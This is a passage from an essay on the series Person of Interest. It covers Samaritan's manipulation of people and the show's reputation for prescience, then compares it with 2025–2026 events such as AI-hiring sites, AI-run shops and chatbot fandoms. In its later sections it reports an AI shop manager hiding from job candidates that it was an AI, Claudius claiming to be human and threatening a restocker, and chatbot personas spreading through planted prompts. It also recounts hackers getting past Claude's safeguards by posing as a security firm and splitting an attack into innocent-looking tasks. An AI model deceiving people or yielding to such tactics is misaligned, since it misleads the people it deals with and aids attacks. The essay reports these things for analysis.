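Rachel Farrow, whom Reese had gone to stop, avoids becoming a murderer only because Jeremy Lambert poisons her abusive husband himself. Doux Reviews contrasted this with the first season, when Reese sent a violent husband to a Mexican prison, even though an abusive husband had killed the woman Reese loved. Finch thinks the orderly city is no better than the disorderly one that follows, because an AI would be judging and sentencing everybody.

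On the day of chaos, Samaritan stops the team from helping people and releases private information, including the names of people in witness protection. Oshiro counts seven protected witnesses dead. Samaritan didn't need to hire or instruct their killers, because the witnesses already had enemies who wanted to find them.

Lambert presents the second day to Root as what life looks like without Samaritan's charity. That is misleading, because New York had gone years without a day like it. The killers did choose to kill, so Samaritan is partly right about people. But Samaritan chose the secret that would do the most damage and made sure it got out.

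Doux Reviews asked why an AI as powerful as Samaritan would bother with abusive husbands when it could start a nuclear war. A reader replied that dealing with such men would take little effort for a system that can do so many things at once. Samaritan was also trying to impress the Machine, which spends its time on such cases.

### Maple

In "M.I.A." (season 4, February 3, 2015), Reese and Root follow Shaw's trail to Maple, a small town in New York State where almost everyone depends on a company called Carrow. People who ask too many questions lose their jobs. The town doctor says an anonymous caller asked his advice during an operation to open someone's skull. He didn't report it because he knew what happened to people who made trouble for the company.

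The mayor, Leslie Thompson, gets her instructions by email, along with threats to kill her if she disobeys. She tells Reese and Root that she had supposedly died in Pittsburgh, then woke up in Maple with a pacemaker. She has good reason to take the threats seriously, since Samaritan later kills a man through his pacemaker. Root drills through Thompson's hand to get the rest of her information, which leads them to Carrow's factory.

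The factory makes transponders for tracking the residents, and Samaritan is testing brain implants on people there. The wounded woman Reese and Root have been following turns out to be Delia Jones, a secretary from the stock exchange. They rescue her, and Finch gives her a new identity. He concludes that Samaritan is treating Maple as an ant farm, making people happy and then changing their conditions to see what they do. TV Tropes' *Season 4, Episode 13* compares the town to the one in Jerome Bixby's short story "It's a Good Life", whose inhabitants live at the mercy of an all-powerful small boy.

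The A.V. Club observed that real communities are experimented on all the time, particularly in education, though more openly, and that real companies influence the towns that depend on them. The Maple experiment is wrong because nobody agreed to take part or can opt out. Exposing it does little to help the residents, since Samaritan abandons the town and Carrow's jobs will presumably disappear, though the reviewer hoped that Maple might do better in the long run by relying on itself.

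### Who is to blame

Samaritan steers people in three ways. It withholds information, arranges their circumstances, or gives them orders, often through someone else.

People can be excused for what they couldn't have known because information was withheld from them, but much less so once they know that somebody is hiding something important. Control knows this when she shoots Said, and so does Garrison when he refuses to act on her warning. The agents in Detroit have a better excuse, since they had only just arrived and nobody had yet refused them an answer, although they worked for a programme that had killed innocent people before.

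Arranging a person's circumstances is often the poorest excuse of the three, though it seems the most sinister. The man at the Board of Elections decided for himself to bring a gun, and he would have been just as guilty if his bosses had fired him for being late. If he was too ill to control himself, that would reduce his blame, but Samaritan's plan wouldn't, even though it makes Samaritan an accomplice he has never heard of. The same is true of whoever killed the seven witnesses. The voters are blameless because neither voting nor forgetting to vote is a crime.

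Mayor Thompson knew she was following someone's orders and that disobedience could kill her. That threat is a strong defence for running the town as Carrow wished, but a weaker one for keeping quiet about the wounded people in its factory. The doctor had only his livelihood to lose. Dawson had even less at stake, because Greer offered him help and didn't threaten him. If Dawson signs a bad law because Greer suggests it, he is responsible for it, even if he doesn't know who is advising Greer.

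### How well Samaritan would have to know people

Many of these plots seem to need an AI that can predict individuals almost perfectly. To kill Lee as planned, Samaritan had to know that a particular man would respond to losing his job by coming back with a gun while Lee was in the building, and that he would shoot Lee as well as the commissioner. The A.V. Club made a similar objection to the 58 rigged elections, arguing that people are less predictable than Samaritan expects and that a plan to control society through politicians has to depend on people.

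Samaritan doesn't have to guess what Blackwell or Claire would do if left alone, because it can have them instructed. If it wants Blackwell in a hospital, Mona can tell him to go there and threaten him if he hesitates. The disadvantage is that Blackwell can tell somebody about Mona, as he told Mona about Root, whereas the gunman at the Board of Elections couldn't have betrayed Samaritan even under interrogation.

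Some of the plots need less foresight than they seem to. Leaking a list of protected witnesses will probably get some of them killed, and Samaritan doesn't have to know which. Weak candidates are also easier to predict, though a governor who repeats whatever Greer tells him may repeat what the next visitor tells him too. Control's test suggests that prediction has limits, since Samaritan would have had no reason to test her if it had been certain what she would do. It also wouldn't need to study people in Maple if it already understood them.

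Constant surveillance makes up for some of this, because Samaritan can see a plan going wrong and try something else. The attempt on Lee is the most implausible of its schemes because so many things have to happen in the right order, and it fails. Samaritan then sends Rousseau, who only needs to know where Lee is. Finch's team does no better at predicting him. It has cut off his phone and internet connection, but he borrows a phone from a maid who knocks at the door. He tells the emergency operator his name before Finch cuts the call, and that is enough for Samaritan to find him.

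## How the series came to be called prescient

*Person of Interest* has a growing reputation for foresight, though some of Samaritan's schemes are hard to believe. Until 2014, critics mostly credited the series with foreseeing government surveillance, and since then they have mostly credited it with foreseeing AI.

### Tinfoil hats

In 2011, some observers called the premise far-fetched. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's secret surveillance, including PRISM, a programme that collected data from large internet companies. The New Republic's *NSA Surveillance on TV* listed the series among shows that had predicted PRISM. That October, Smithsonian magazine called the series "ahead of the curve", and the Paley Center, a television museum in New York, advertised an evening with the cast by saying the disclosures had made it even more relevant.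 Nolan told Smithsonian he had felt jubilation mixed with horror. In January 2014, according to iNFOnews' *‘Person of Interest’ producer says NSA surveillance revelations vindicate show’s premise*, he admitted to gloating briefly and said the leaks had "validated our decision to wear tinfoil hats."

The series was praised because, two years before the leaks, it was a popular drama telling viewers every week that the government had a secret system that watched everyone. Its creators had already studied Total Information Awareness, which was public knowledge, and they gave Michael Emerson a book about a surveillance system that the government had built and then shelved. The novelist Peter Watts pointed out that William Binney, an NSA official, had got into trouble for objecting to the agency's conduct almost ten years before the series began, and that hardly anyone noticed at the time.

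In April 2014, after the episode in which Vigilance leaks the existence of Northern Lights, io9's *Person of Interest Is Making Political Science Fiction Relevant Again* made an early comparison of the series with real events. It treated the series as an alternate history and found differences as well as similarities. In the series, mass surveillance stops terrorist attacks, which the NSA's real programmes did not appear to have done. The fictional leak comes from an armed underground that sneaks into the FBI, whereas Snowden copied files at a computer because the NSA's security was so poor. The reviewer thought everybody in the series was more competent than in real life, and admired it less for its accuracy than for asking what might happen if people took up arms to defend their privacy.

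### From surveillance to AI

One reviewer noticed the show's other subject, artificial intelligence, early. In May 2013, a month before the Snowden leaks, Gizmodo's *On Person of Interest, we confront the tragedy of AI life* called the Machine the most interesting part of "Zero Day". Most other reviewers noticed the subject later, with help from the producers.

At the start of season 4, Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital privacy, published a set of interviews with the cast and with Plageman. In Maass's *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Plageman says that people used to ask whether the surveillance was science fiction, and that after Snowden nobody did. The series needed a new question, and he thought AI was the best one. He compared the race to build it to the Manhattan Project, except that the competitors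 now included young Silicon Valley billionaires as well as governments. He told readers to look up DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought that January. Emerson said that events had shown there was no fiction in the surveillance plot, and hoped nobody would have to say the same about an AI that dominated the world. Maass himself still valued the series mainly for explaining surveillance to a wide audience. (He was also glad to see the back of Vigilance, which he found silly.)

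By January 2015, io9 was praising the series for depicting an AI takeover that most people in the story don't know about, unlike the open war of the *Terminator* films. "We love playfully predicting the future," Nolan told the site. He added that the series seemed fanciful until viewers realised that what it showed was real but hadn't reached the newspapers yet. He enjoyed being seen as prescient more then than he did ten years later.

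Watts's essay appeared that April. He had given up on the series after a month in 2011 because the Machine seemed to be only a device for delivering each week's victim. A scene at the start of season 2 won him over. Reese asks the Machine for help through a street camera, then a payphone rings and he hears a string of code words, each cut from a different person's voice. Watts liked that the Machine was awake without being anything like a person. He called the series perhaps the most "consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen.

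Watts, though, used the word "prescient" in writing about surveillance. In his view, the series could respond to Snowden so quickly because it had been heading that way from the start. He also admired a storyline about a phone assistant whose makers designed it to boost their sponsors' sales. When someone asks it for a suicide hotline, it offers an advertisement for a book on ways to kill yourself.

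In *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine*, a short piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, Soave praised the series for what he saw as countless examples of the folly of letting a government give up liberty for security. Maass had liked something similar, although by now the government in the show had lost control of both AIs.

Praise for the show grew stronger with the finale in June 2016. io9's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* called it one of the best science fiction series ever broadcast and credited the writers with making a fight between two computers work on screen. In October, the programmer Simon Willison called it "by far the smartest fictional depiction of artificial intelligence" he had seen, in an answer to a question on MetaFilter (*Tell me when to quit*).

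The same month, the critic Abigail Nussbaum gave the fullest reasons for such praise in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*. She argued that most television science fiction uses its ideas to decorate adventure stories, while this series explored how a being like the Machine would change society. She thought the series conveyed how differently such a being would see the world, since the Machine has to live through every plan it rejects as well as the one it chooses. She disliked the finale because it tried to undo the change that such beings had brought about.

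Nussbaum, who has a grounding in computer science, was also pleased to recognise the decision tree in "If-Then-Else", which she called a core component of all real AI design. That claim was too strong even in 2016, and it has aged worse than the rest of her essay, because the language models behind the later AI boom don't normally work by building a tree of possible moves and comparing the branches.

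These critics praised the series for taking AI seriously. None of them claimed that it had predicted real AI, because in 2016 there was little to compare it with.

### What the scholars objected to

Academic writers have been more critical. *The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) analyzes the first four seasons using the work of the sociologist Frank Furedi. Furedi argues that since September 11, Western politics has focused only on whether a disaster is possible, not on how probable it is. On this reasoning, the worst might always happen, so someone has to act at once, without waiting for much evidence. Ordinary people come to see themselves as weak and in need of protection.

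The two scholars find this outlook in the premise of the series. A number may belong to a victim or a killer, so anyone could be an enemy, and most of the people whose numbers come up need rescuing. The scholars count 16 victims and 7 aggressors in season 1, and 20 victims and 1 aggressor in season 3. Finch's team can act because it has money, information and weapons, but it never considers political action. Vigilance, the only group that organises against surveillance, turns out to be Decima's creation. The scholars conclude that the series criticises the government only timidly and teaches its audience to accept the status quo.

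Their point about Vigilance is a good one, but the twist can also support the opposite reading. A company stages terrorism so that a frightened government will buy its surveillance system, which is about as directly as a network drama is likely to attack the politics of fear. However, the series gives viewers who take that lesson no honest protest movement to admire. *How Person of Interest resisted falling into the post-9/11 TV trap* (2016), published in the student newspaper The Peak, was much more favourable and credited the series with a real discussion of privacy and of freedom against security. Even Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez concede some realism, noting that the team's listening through other people's phones may look like fantasy, but that Glenn Greenwald's book on Snowden describes the US government as able to do it.

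*Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a note on the scholarly site MediaCommons, argues that the series makes a fetish of data mining, because the heroes use it to find people to save. But it describes the show's insistence that nobody can escape surveillance as "anything but sanguine".

In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, Grondin and Hogue (2023) argue that the series, which their subtitle calls a cautionary tale, mostly fails as one. They say it makes surveillance seem ordinary and adds to the hype about big data as a cure for everything, because it is uncritical about AI's ability to detect security risks.

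Script lines quoted by Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez give New York eight million people and a killing every 18 hours, or four every three days. Suppose the Machine wrongly flagged just one New Yorker in 100,000 each day. Finch would receive about 80 people a day who were neither in danger nor a threat to anyone, along with one or two real cases, and he would spend nearly all his time following the wrong people. In the series he gets about one number a week, and it is almost always right. The thirty numbers in "SNAFU" are the main exception.

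Nussbaum had made a related complaint in 2016, writing that the series never questions whether terrorists threaten Americans every day and that this fatally weakens its criticism of the surveillance state. Her complaint and io9's remarks about competence are the strongest objections to the series' reputation on surveillance. The series was right that the government was collecting everyone's data, but it assumed that the data would reveal who was about to kill somebody.

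### The AI boom

Interest revived once the public had chatbots to compare the series with. *Este thriller de acción es la mejor serie sobre IA* (Morillo, 2024), an article in the Spanish news site El Español, called it the best series about AI and a fairly precise prophecy of present-day technology. In May 2025, Semafor reported that it was "having a moment" and said that the about ten million people who had watched it on Thursday nights had unknowingly received a tutorial on AI. It was the fifth most watched show in the United States in 2012–13, yet few critics had taken it seriously. One who did, Kate Aurthur of BuzzFeed, called it the most subversive show on television.

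Nolan told Semafor that people now talk to him about *Person of Interest* more than almost anything else he has made. He denied having a gift for prophecy and said the pieces had been "right there if you cared to look at them." He had begun thinking about AI in 2006, while writing *Interstellar*. The surveillance plot grew out of *The Dark Knight*, in which Batman turns the city's phones into a tracking system. Nolan realised that handling so much data would take neural networks.

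He did make one forecast that people can check, telling Aurthur in 2014 that he was "pretty confident" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, would emerge within ten years. Semafor wrote that this had sounded bizarre to most people then and "now seems about right". Whether it was right depends on how much an AI has to do to count as general, and people in the field disagree about that. It was still a better guess than most viewers would have made.

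The forecast was Nolan's, however, and the series gives a very different date. Root tells her psychiatrist that the Machine was born on New Year's Day 2002. Anyone who credits the series with predicting when AI would arrive has to ignore this date, although a thriller's backstory need not be accurate.

The fifteenth anniversary brought more praise, though less detail. In *15 Years Ago Today*, on SlashFilm, Motamayor (2026) credited the series with "prescient thoughts on AI". Two weeks later, in *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, on the Spanish technology blog Microsiervos, Wicho (2026) wrote that the series was even more relevant than when it began. He named themes that had since come into the news, including whether an AI's aims match people's needs, which decisions people should leave to it, and its use in choosing targets in war. The Swiss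 magazine Le Regard Libre wrote that Sam Altman and Elon Musk each claim to be the Harold Finch of real life.

### How much foresight it took

Two later accounts make the series look slightly further ahead of its time than it was. Morillo wrote in 2024 that the series had begun almost 15 years earlier, but the actual gap was 13 years. Wicho puts it almost 15 years ahead of ChatGPT, which came out 11 years after the pilot.

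The choice of examples matters more, because a series with 103 episodes contains hundreds of inventions and a critic in 2025 can pick the ones that now look familiar. Semafor gives three: the Machine understands speech and predicts behaviour, its followers fight over games consoles for their graphics processors, and its rival steals generators because it needs energy. Nobody lists the payphones, the armed privacy movement or the superintelligence that fits in a briefcase. Still, the examples have some value, because an AI that needed scarce chips and a great deal of electricity was unusual on network television in 2014, when most fictional AIs seemed to need no physical resources.

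The creators also had expert help. Nolan credits the technical details to his team of writers, along with Musk and two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Their help explains the series' foresight but doesn't make it less real, since any other drama could have asked the same people. But it means the series' picture of AI wasn't independent of the companies that later seemed to confirm it. Any resemblance to what they built may be partly because they had described their plans to Nolan.

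Fiction may also influence AI research. Nolan says that some AI researchers have told him they are basing ideas about memory on *Westworld*, his later series about robots in a theme park. He wasn't sure "whether to react with alarm or feel flattered". The robots become conscious through traces of memories that their owners thought they had erased. *Person of Interest* had used a similar idea three years before *Westworld* began, when Finch erased the Machine's memories every night and the Machine found a way round it. If engineers copy a story, its accuracy is weaker evidence of the writer's foresight.

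On balance, Nolan seems right that the series reflects good research more than prophecy. Its writers noticed things that other television writers could have found but mostly didn't.

### The people missing from the praise

Critics rarely mean the human operatives when they call the series prescient. Ten of the longer pieces make a fair sample: the four on io9, including Maass's interviews, and those by Watts, Nussbaum, Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, Trapero-Llobera, Semafor and Wicho. All ten mention somebody who works for an AI, even if only Root or the team, but only three discuss in any depth how the AIs use people.

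io9's piece on the finale describes the war as "man and machine versus man and machine". The reviewer writes that the Machine has a team it is fond of, while Samaritan has pawns. This is true of Finch and Blackwell, but it hardly fits the clerks who typed the Machine's memories or the snipers it hired for the finale.

Nussbaum thinks the helpers on each side differ in the kind of god they want. She uses Greer and Claire Mahoney to show how people who have lost faith in the world might welcome a god that promises order. She also describes the typists, but she focuses on the room full of printouts, which she calls the inside of the Machine's brain, rather than on the people typing.

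Trapero-Llobera (2020) comes closest of any scholar, in *Tales from the cyborg society*, which compares the series with the Japanese animation *Psycho-Pass*, the British drama *Humans* and the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. She draws on Michel Foucault's work on power to argue that a system like Samaritan depends on people who support it without realising. She thinks *Person of Interest* is valuable because it shows "the citizens' unconscious collaboration" in establishing a single ideology. She means society as a whole, though, not people who unknowingly carry out tasks. She mentions Thornhill only as a homage to Hitchcock.

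Trapero-Llobera also compares Root to a video game character, with the Machine as the player. The comparison suits the gunfights, in which Root shoots where the Machine tells her to. It doesn't account for their argument in the hospital about whether Root will kill her doctor, because a player doesn't have to persuade a game character.

Outside this sample, Parke and TV Obsessive write at length about Root, and in 2020 a fan blogger, owlmoose, praised the final battle as one between AIs, "facilitated by human agents". Five of the ten pieces in the sample appeared after the series ended, and none of them mentions Jeff Blackwell. Critics mostly compared the series with current news, at first Snowden and later chatbots. Semafor's list even attributes the theft of the generators to Samaritan, the "malignant AI rival", although Greer's human employees stole them before Samaritan was running.

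Nolan's own worries about AI have shifted toward people like the show's operatives. In a 2024 interview that Semafor quotes, he said he feared "humans misusing or being misled by these technologies" rather than a robot like the one Evan Rachel Wood plays in *Westworld*. He expected AI's manipulation of public opinion to be a disaster.

The human operatives are also central to the claim that somebody else had the idea first. In a comment under Watts's essay, a reader called Mister_DK described the series as little more than a fan's sequel to *Rule 34*, a novel by Charles Stross. The novel came out in July 2011, after CBS had ordered the series, so it can't have inspired the pilot. The reader allowed that the original pitch might be a coincidence, but suspected that the writers had read the book by the time AI became prominent in the story. The reader's only evidence was that the sort of people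 who write such a series would also read such a novel.

The reader recognised an AI from *Rule 34* that guides investigators with hints, sometimes uses a good-hearted criminal, and sets off many apparently random events that together make its intended result more likely. Samaritan handles New York in much the same way, and few of the series' admirers have described its method as exactly as this reader did.

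## What AI systems have and have not done with human helpers by 2026

The critics who called the series prescient paid little attention to its operatives. By 2026, the operatives could be compared with real people who ran errands for AI agents, worked in shops managed by a language model, campaigned to save a chatbot, or bombed targets with an AI's help.

### Errands for hire

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. One of the slogans on the site's home page is "Give your AI a body." An agent can search for workers by skill, place and price, post a paid task, and pay through escrow, where the site holds the money until the customer approves the work.

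Many people want the work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026). The figure had reached 776,000 when JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) appeared in July, and in early December the home page claimed more than 787,000 profiles. The page also shows how many countries appear on those profiles and how many publications have featured the site, but not how many jobs workers have completed.

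That number is probably small. On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 publicly visible listings. Together these had places for 12,049 workers and had attracted 50,953 applications, but only about 295 of the places were filled. (The paper at one point calls these 295 listings, which can't be right, because more than half of the listings were still open.) The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker. One of the researchers tried a job himself. He followed an Instagram page, as the listing asked, and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing.

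The market looked hardly any healthier on May 31, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. RentAHuman had 980 of the listings, one rival site had one, and another had none.

It is also unclear how many of the employers are AIs. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other listings that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779 tasks. The site labelled the requesters of 676 tasks as human and those of 72 as agents or bots, and those 72 came from only 20 names. The labels aren't reliable. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had arrived through connections meant for software, and the site labelled all of them "human". People can use those connections too, so the 99 may not all have come from AIs. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that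 most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

Pérez Colomé found two jobs that people had completed. In Budapest, a worker earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." The customer was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site, so the sign seems to have been untrue. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, but the listing gave no reason for the task.

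The Porto job resembles jobs in the series in that the worker does it for the money, without knowing who wants the video or what it is for. But anyone who dislikes a €9 errand can ignore it, while Jeff Blackwell, whom Samaritan hired through a job offer, faced prison if he stopped. The errand most likely came from another curious customer trying out the site.

A stronger reason for concern is that people already use RentAHuman to buy help with fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that paid workers to open accounts for somebody else, pose as another person or get round a login check. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspicious listings, with one false alarm, but the site wasn't using any such rules. In the clearest cases, a human had the bad intention and the software only made it easier to act on. Rules like these also check one listing at a time, so they can miss a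 plan split into separate errands. Root splits up her plan this way in *Person of Interest*, where neither the car thief nor the janitor she used could have guessed that both errands concerned a processor. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, says that a filter on a real marketplace would likewise have to recognise a dangerous combination of harmless-looking steps. It also warns that the evidence from RentAHuman is too limited to show how common abuse is.

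The company has bigger plans. Its profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, lists a team of three and mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company has also begun to pitch the site on its home page to anybody who needs something done, which suggests that AI customers alone didn't bring in enough business.

### Shops with an AI for a manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has gone further than RentAHuman in putting an AI in charge of people. It began with a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, run by a version of Anthropic's model Claude called Claudius and restocked by people from Andon Labs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". When one of the restockers pointed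 out that a colleague Claudius had mentioned didn't exist, Claudius threatened to look for another restocking service.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, on Union Street in San Francisco. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the company signed a three-year lease and told Luna, an agent that ran on Claude, to open a store and make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired staff, whom it supervises through security cameras, email and a phone line.

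Luna most resembles Samaritan in how it hired people. It posted job advertisements and interviewed candidates by phone. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account, it chose not to tell some of them that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. Anyone it hired would have found out, because the shop is famous for having an AI manager. Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the workers. It guarantees their pay and has promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that the company added "For now."

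The promise held in August, when Luna became possibly the first AI manager to fire someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, so it kept giving warnings and arranging extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended letting the person go. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, since Luna thought a person should have the conversation. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

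The Machine also depended on its staff for its memory, but the clerks at the Thornhill Corporation did not know they were restoring it. Andon Labs, by contrast, knew exactly what was missing from Luna's memory and could have chosen not to restore it.

The staff don't seem to be in awe of Luna. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), one calls his work "the easiest job I've ever had" and his boss "a damn near non-entity". Another clerk, Felix Carson, sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor empty. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still calls Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible about time off. These details come from press coverage collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026),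 which also reports that the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September.

Andon Labs' second experiment with staff is a café in Stockholm. Its manager runs on Google's Gemini and is called Mona, by coincidence the same name as Blackwell's recruiter. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and hired baristas, whom it instructs over the messaging service Slack. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. According to Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), the company blamed such mistakes on Mona's limited memory, because it forgot what it had already bought. Within about a month of opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Less than $5,000 of its $21,000 budget remained, though some of the money had gone on setting up (Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) gives the same figures).

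The programmer Simon Willison, who had admired the series' AIs ten years earlier, quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove (*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026). Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas explained that they would probably explode. The staff now display its odder purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

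The experiments show that people will take ordinary jobs under an AI manager and feel free to correct it. However, Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the start-up behind it, and concedes that writing about the firing helped with that. The company did disclose the incident with the eggs, which it would probably have left out of an advertisement. In June, Petersson described the businesses as having no human decision-makers, but two months later humans had to start the process of firing someone, approve the result and deliver the news. The company had a good reason to intervene, because a real person's job was at stake, but its interventions make it hard to know what Luna would do alone.

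### Devotion to a chatbot

Root worshipped the Machine and would have done almost anything to keep it alive. The nearest real equivalent is the campaign to save GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many people used for company as well as work. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the slogan "keep4o", some writing as though a friend had died, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

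The campaign therefore kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. The company changed its plans because enough people were attached to the model, a much simpler form of protection than those Samaritan arranged for itself.

But there is no evidence that GPT-4o organised any of it. The model answered people who wrote to it, and its warm, flattering manner made some of them fond of it. Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) examines 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users had grown attached to the model as a companion, while others had built their work around it. Lai found that the sudden loss of choice did much to turn private complaints into a collective protest. Much of this is how customers react when any company withdraws a product they like. Unlike Root, who was serving the Machine's purposes, most of these users wanted their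 own lives to go on as before.

In September 2025, Adele Lopez published the essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* on the forum LessWrong. It describes cases she collected, mostly from Reddit and mostly involving GPT-4o, in which a chatbot adopted a mystical persona that talked about spirals and awakening. Users then acted on the persona's behalf by founding online communities, campaigning for AI rights and passing messages between their chatbot and other people's. Some posted what Lopez calls seeds, which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in a stranger's chatbot. She found that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the people involved.

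These users are closer to being operatives than the people who wanted GPT-4o back. They believe an AI has given them a task, and they carry it out because they think it matters. If Lopez is right, a persona can spread from one chatbot to another with human help.

This doesn't mean that any chatbot planned it. People copy chain letters even though the letters have no intentions, and a prompt that produces messages about spreading the prompt could spread the same way. Users may also do much to shape the personas. If someone asks a flattering chatbot whether it is secretly awake, and is pleased when it says yes, it will give more answers like that. Lopez's cases come from people who chose to post about their experiences, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

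Root also had much better grounds for her faith, because when the Machine told her where gunmen were standing, she soon found out that it was right. A persona that announces a coming age of human and machine harmony gives its followers nothing they can check. They are freer than Root in one respect, since they can close the chat window and nobody will come after them. That may be little comfort to a lonely or seriously ill person who has come to depend on the persona.

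### A thousand targets in a day

In the most serious real case, officials acted on a machine's output. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

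The cause is disputed. Press reports, citing American officials, have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it had not released them by November 26.

The accounts are less contradictory than they sound. Software can work as its makers intended and still present a school as a military target because the record it uses is old. So Palantir could be right about its product, and the officials could be right that people trusted it too much. A sceptic can fairly add that armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps long before anyone had AI, and that ignoring a warning is a human failure. But AI may have reduced the time available to catch the mistake.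 A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers share that work, but somebody still has to find time to check that each building matches its record.

The language model's role is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

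This case is more like the ISA's mistake over Owen Matthews than Samaritan's steering of Control and other officials, because nothing suggests that Maven deliberately misled anyone. ISA agents tried to kill Matthews because they misread why the Machine had flagged him. The officers in 2026 knew far more than those agents about where their information came from. They knew they were using software and who made it, and they could presumably have looked at the evidence behind a target, which the Machine never allowed. This ought to have made them better at catching errors, and it also makes them more responsible for the ones they missed.

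Unlike Michael Cole, who could not refuse a number, an officer can refuse a target. But refusing requires doubt, and people doubt a system less when it is usually right, as Cole and Shaw did with Research.

### Where events took another course

The companies that built AI announced it, set a monthly price and advertised it, whereas Nolan liked to imagine that an AI had already taken over and nobody had noticed. More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them give it tasks rather than take tasks from it. They can open a chatbot and check whether it flatters people or makes things up, which nobody in the series could do with the Machine. Some secrecy remains, as the wait for the Pentagon's findings shows, but it mostly concerns what particular institutions do with AI rather than its existence.

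The series also needed two AIs at war, each with its own people. The real market has many models, and they aren't divided into sides like that. Andon Labs uses Claude to run its shop and Gemini to run its café. Thousands of unrelated customers can also use the same model at once. In the spring of 2026, one copy of Claude was managing a clerk's days off in San Francisco while another, according to the reports, was part of a targeting system, so it would make little sense to ask whose side Claude was on. Nolan's remark about a "pantheon" of AIs was closer to the truth than the two he put on screen, although he expected the AIs to compete by using people against each other, and at present companies do most of the competing.

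The biggest difference from the series is that AI often doesn't need human operatives. The fictional AIs used people because they lacked bodies and needed secrecy, and the lack of a body still matters. "There's no API for a coffee maker," Lukas Petersson joked to Fortune, meaning that software can't operate one. But Luna orders stock with a card, and Mona set up the café's internet connection and its accounts with wholesalers. Pérez Colomé reports that only half the jobs on RentAHuman require a physical body.

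In the clearest example of direct action, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, reports that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. To get past Claude's safety training, the hackers told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Samaritan's recruiters treated Blackwell in much the same way, but in this case people hid the purpose of the tasks from an AI.

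### No known Samaritan

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI running a covert network of people for its own purposes. Some reports come close to parts of that description.

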